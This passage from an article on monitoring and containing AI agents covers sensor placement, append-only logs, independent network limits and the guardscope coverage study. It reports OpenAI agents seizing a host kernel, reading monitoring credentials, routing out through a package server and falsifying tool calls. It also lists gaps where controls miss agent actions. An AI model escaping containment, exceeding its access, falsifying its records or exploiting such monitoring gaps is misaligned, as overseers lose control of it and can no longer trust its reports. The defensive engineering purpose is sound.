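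The assumption is still a useful design rule. Agents took control of a host's kernel at OpenAI, so an operator who gives a capable agent a shell shouldn't rely on the container alone. A summarising agent without a shell has far fewer ways to attack, and ordinary container limits may be enough.

The more runs there are, the more likely it is that an agent eventually becomes malicious. Suppose an agent does something seriously unauthorised in one run in 10,000, whether because of planted instructions or its own persistence. A company with 200 runs a day has 73,000 a year, and a 99.9% chance of at least one such run. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is 7%. Nobody has a reliable figure for the rate in ordinary deployments. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce its agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less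 than 1% of the original level, so figures from research tests probably exaggerate the risk.

Assuming that an agent is malicious is therefore reasonable when deciding what it can reach, since one bad run may be enough to lose a database. The assumption is too strong for interpreting alarms, because it would set the base rate in Axelsson's formula to 1. Every alarm would then count as true, and the operator would have to kill every agent that set one off.

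It can also make the system hard to use. If the rule against outgoing data covers every connection, an agent whose model runs on a provider's machines loses contact with the model as soon as it reads a sensitive file. The operator has to exempt that connection, which then carries the file's contents to the provider.

Lu and colleagues report no tests of protection, speed or false alarms. Their solver checks the configuration, so a mistake in the translation to system calls could still leave a gap. The design inspects arguments as each call begins, but the paper doesn't discuss what happens if the program changes them afterwards.

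### Where to put the sensor, logs and network limit

The sensor should run outside the agent's container. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including one designed mainly for security, and found that all of them enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input. An agent taken over by such input may therefore also have access to the file controls. If the sensor has to run in the same virtual machine as the agent, the operator should keep a second control on the host.

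The agent should have no privileges over the sensor, including the ability to restart it, edit its rules, load eBPF programs or read its credentials. Agents that manage a cluster need particular care, because a general permission to manage pods may include the sensor's pods. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's monitoring sensors, so the operator should also keep the sensor's credentials out of any store that the workload's identity can open.

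Logs should go to another machine under an identity that can add records but cannot change or delete them. The agent's own transcript cannot replace these logs, because it may contain false entries. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. The figure is approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI for the analysis. Even a few false entries are a good reason to compare a transcript with kernel events stored elsewhere.

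The network limit should also not rely on the sensor or the host's kernel, because a firewall on separate equipment can still block connections after an intruder has taken over the host. OpenAI is now putting two independent layers of network control around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

Every service that the firewall allows becomes part of the boundary. At OpenAI, an internal package server became the agents' main route to the internet. Operators should therefore restrict the server's own outgoing connections, give each workload separate credentials and monitor the server as closely as the agent.

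### What guardscope measured

Even a well-placed control may check only part of an agent's activity. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight designs for a control. The paths include direct file operations, background processes, scheduled jobs, work delegated to other agents, and calls to tool servers, which are separate programs that provide tools to the harness.

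For each design, the researchers worked out which paths the control should check. They then replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness and compared the control's records with the kernel events that Tracee recorded throughout. An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, prevented if something outside the policy blocked it, and bypassed if it took effect without a check.

| Position of the control | Paths it should always check, of 15 | Result for the 15 actions |
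|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing checked |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | HTTP tool calls checked |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | HTTP tool calls checked, two network actions prevented |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | All seven tool calls checked |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | All seven tool calls checked |
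| Harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 | All seven tool calls checked |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | All seven tool calls checked |
| Kernel, using ActPlane | 13 | Seven of the other eight actions checked |

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gave more detail about the tool calls but covered no additional actions. ActPlane, the kernel control, covered almost the opposite set. It checked seven actions, refusing one, and missed all seven tool calls and one network action that fell into a documented gap in its hooks. By these counts, ActPlane and the harness's own permissions would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together.

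The paper's claim that the runs confirmed its predictions is too generous to the kernel design. It predicted that a control in the kernel could check tool calls, but ActPlane checked none of them because its hooks didn't cover those calls, although its position would have allowed it to. The 15 actions also used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the predictions remain untested. Even when a control checks an action, it can still make the wrong decision about it.

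Toyoda and colleagues mention trying ActPlane on three kernel versions, and its programs loaded on only one. An operator who updates the kernel without testing the sensor could lose this protection altogether.

### Running a coverage test

An operator can apply the same method to their own agent in a test cluster:

1. List the ways the agent can act, including programs that keep running after a tool call and jobs that another service runs later.
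2. Prepare several harmless actions for each, such as writing a temporary file or contacting a test server. Give every action its own marker in the file name or request.
3. Start a reference sensor that the control can't change, and record the versions of the kernel, harness, control and sensor.
4. Try one action that the policy must refuse. Continue only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log.
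5. Replay the actions from a script, without a model, so that every run is the same.
6. Match the control's records with the reference record and classify each action as checked, prevented, bypassed or unclear.
7. For each refusal, confirm that the file doesn't exist or that the test server received nothing.

The fourth step matters because every action would look like a bypass if the control hadn't finished starting. The last step also compensates for a weakness in the reference, Tracee, which uses eBPF like many of the controls an operator might test. Tracee and the control could therefore miss the same event, but the test server would still log the request.

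The results should list each path separately, because a single percentage depends on the mix of actions in the test. ActPlane checked 7 of 15 actions, or 47%, but would have checked 7 of 22, or 32%, if the test had contained 14 tool calls instead of 7.

Operators should repeat the test after every update to the kernel, harness or sensor. The replay doesn't include what an agent would try after a refusal, so operators also need to run the real agent on a blocked task. If the agent tries a new kind of action, they should add it to the list for the next replay.
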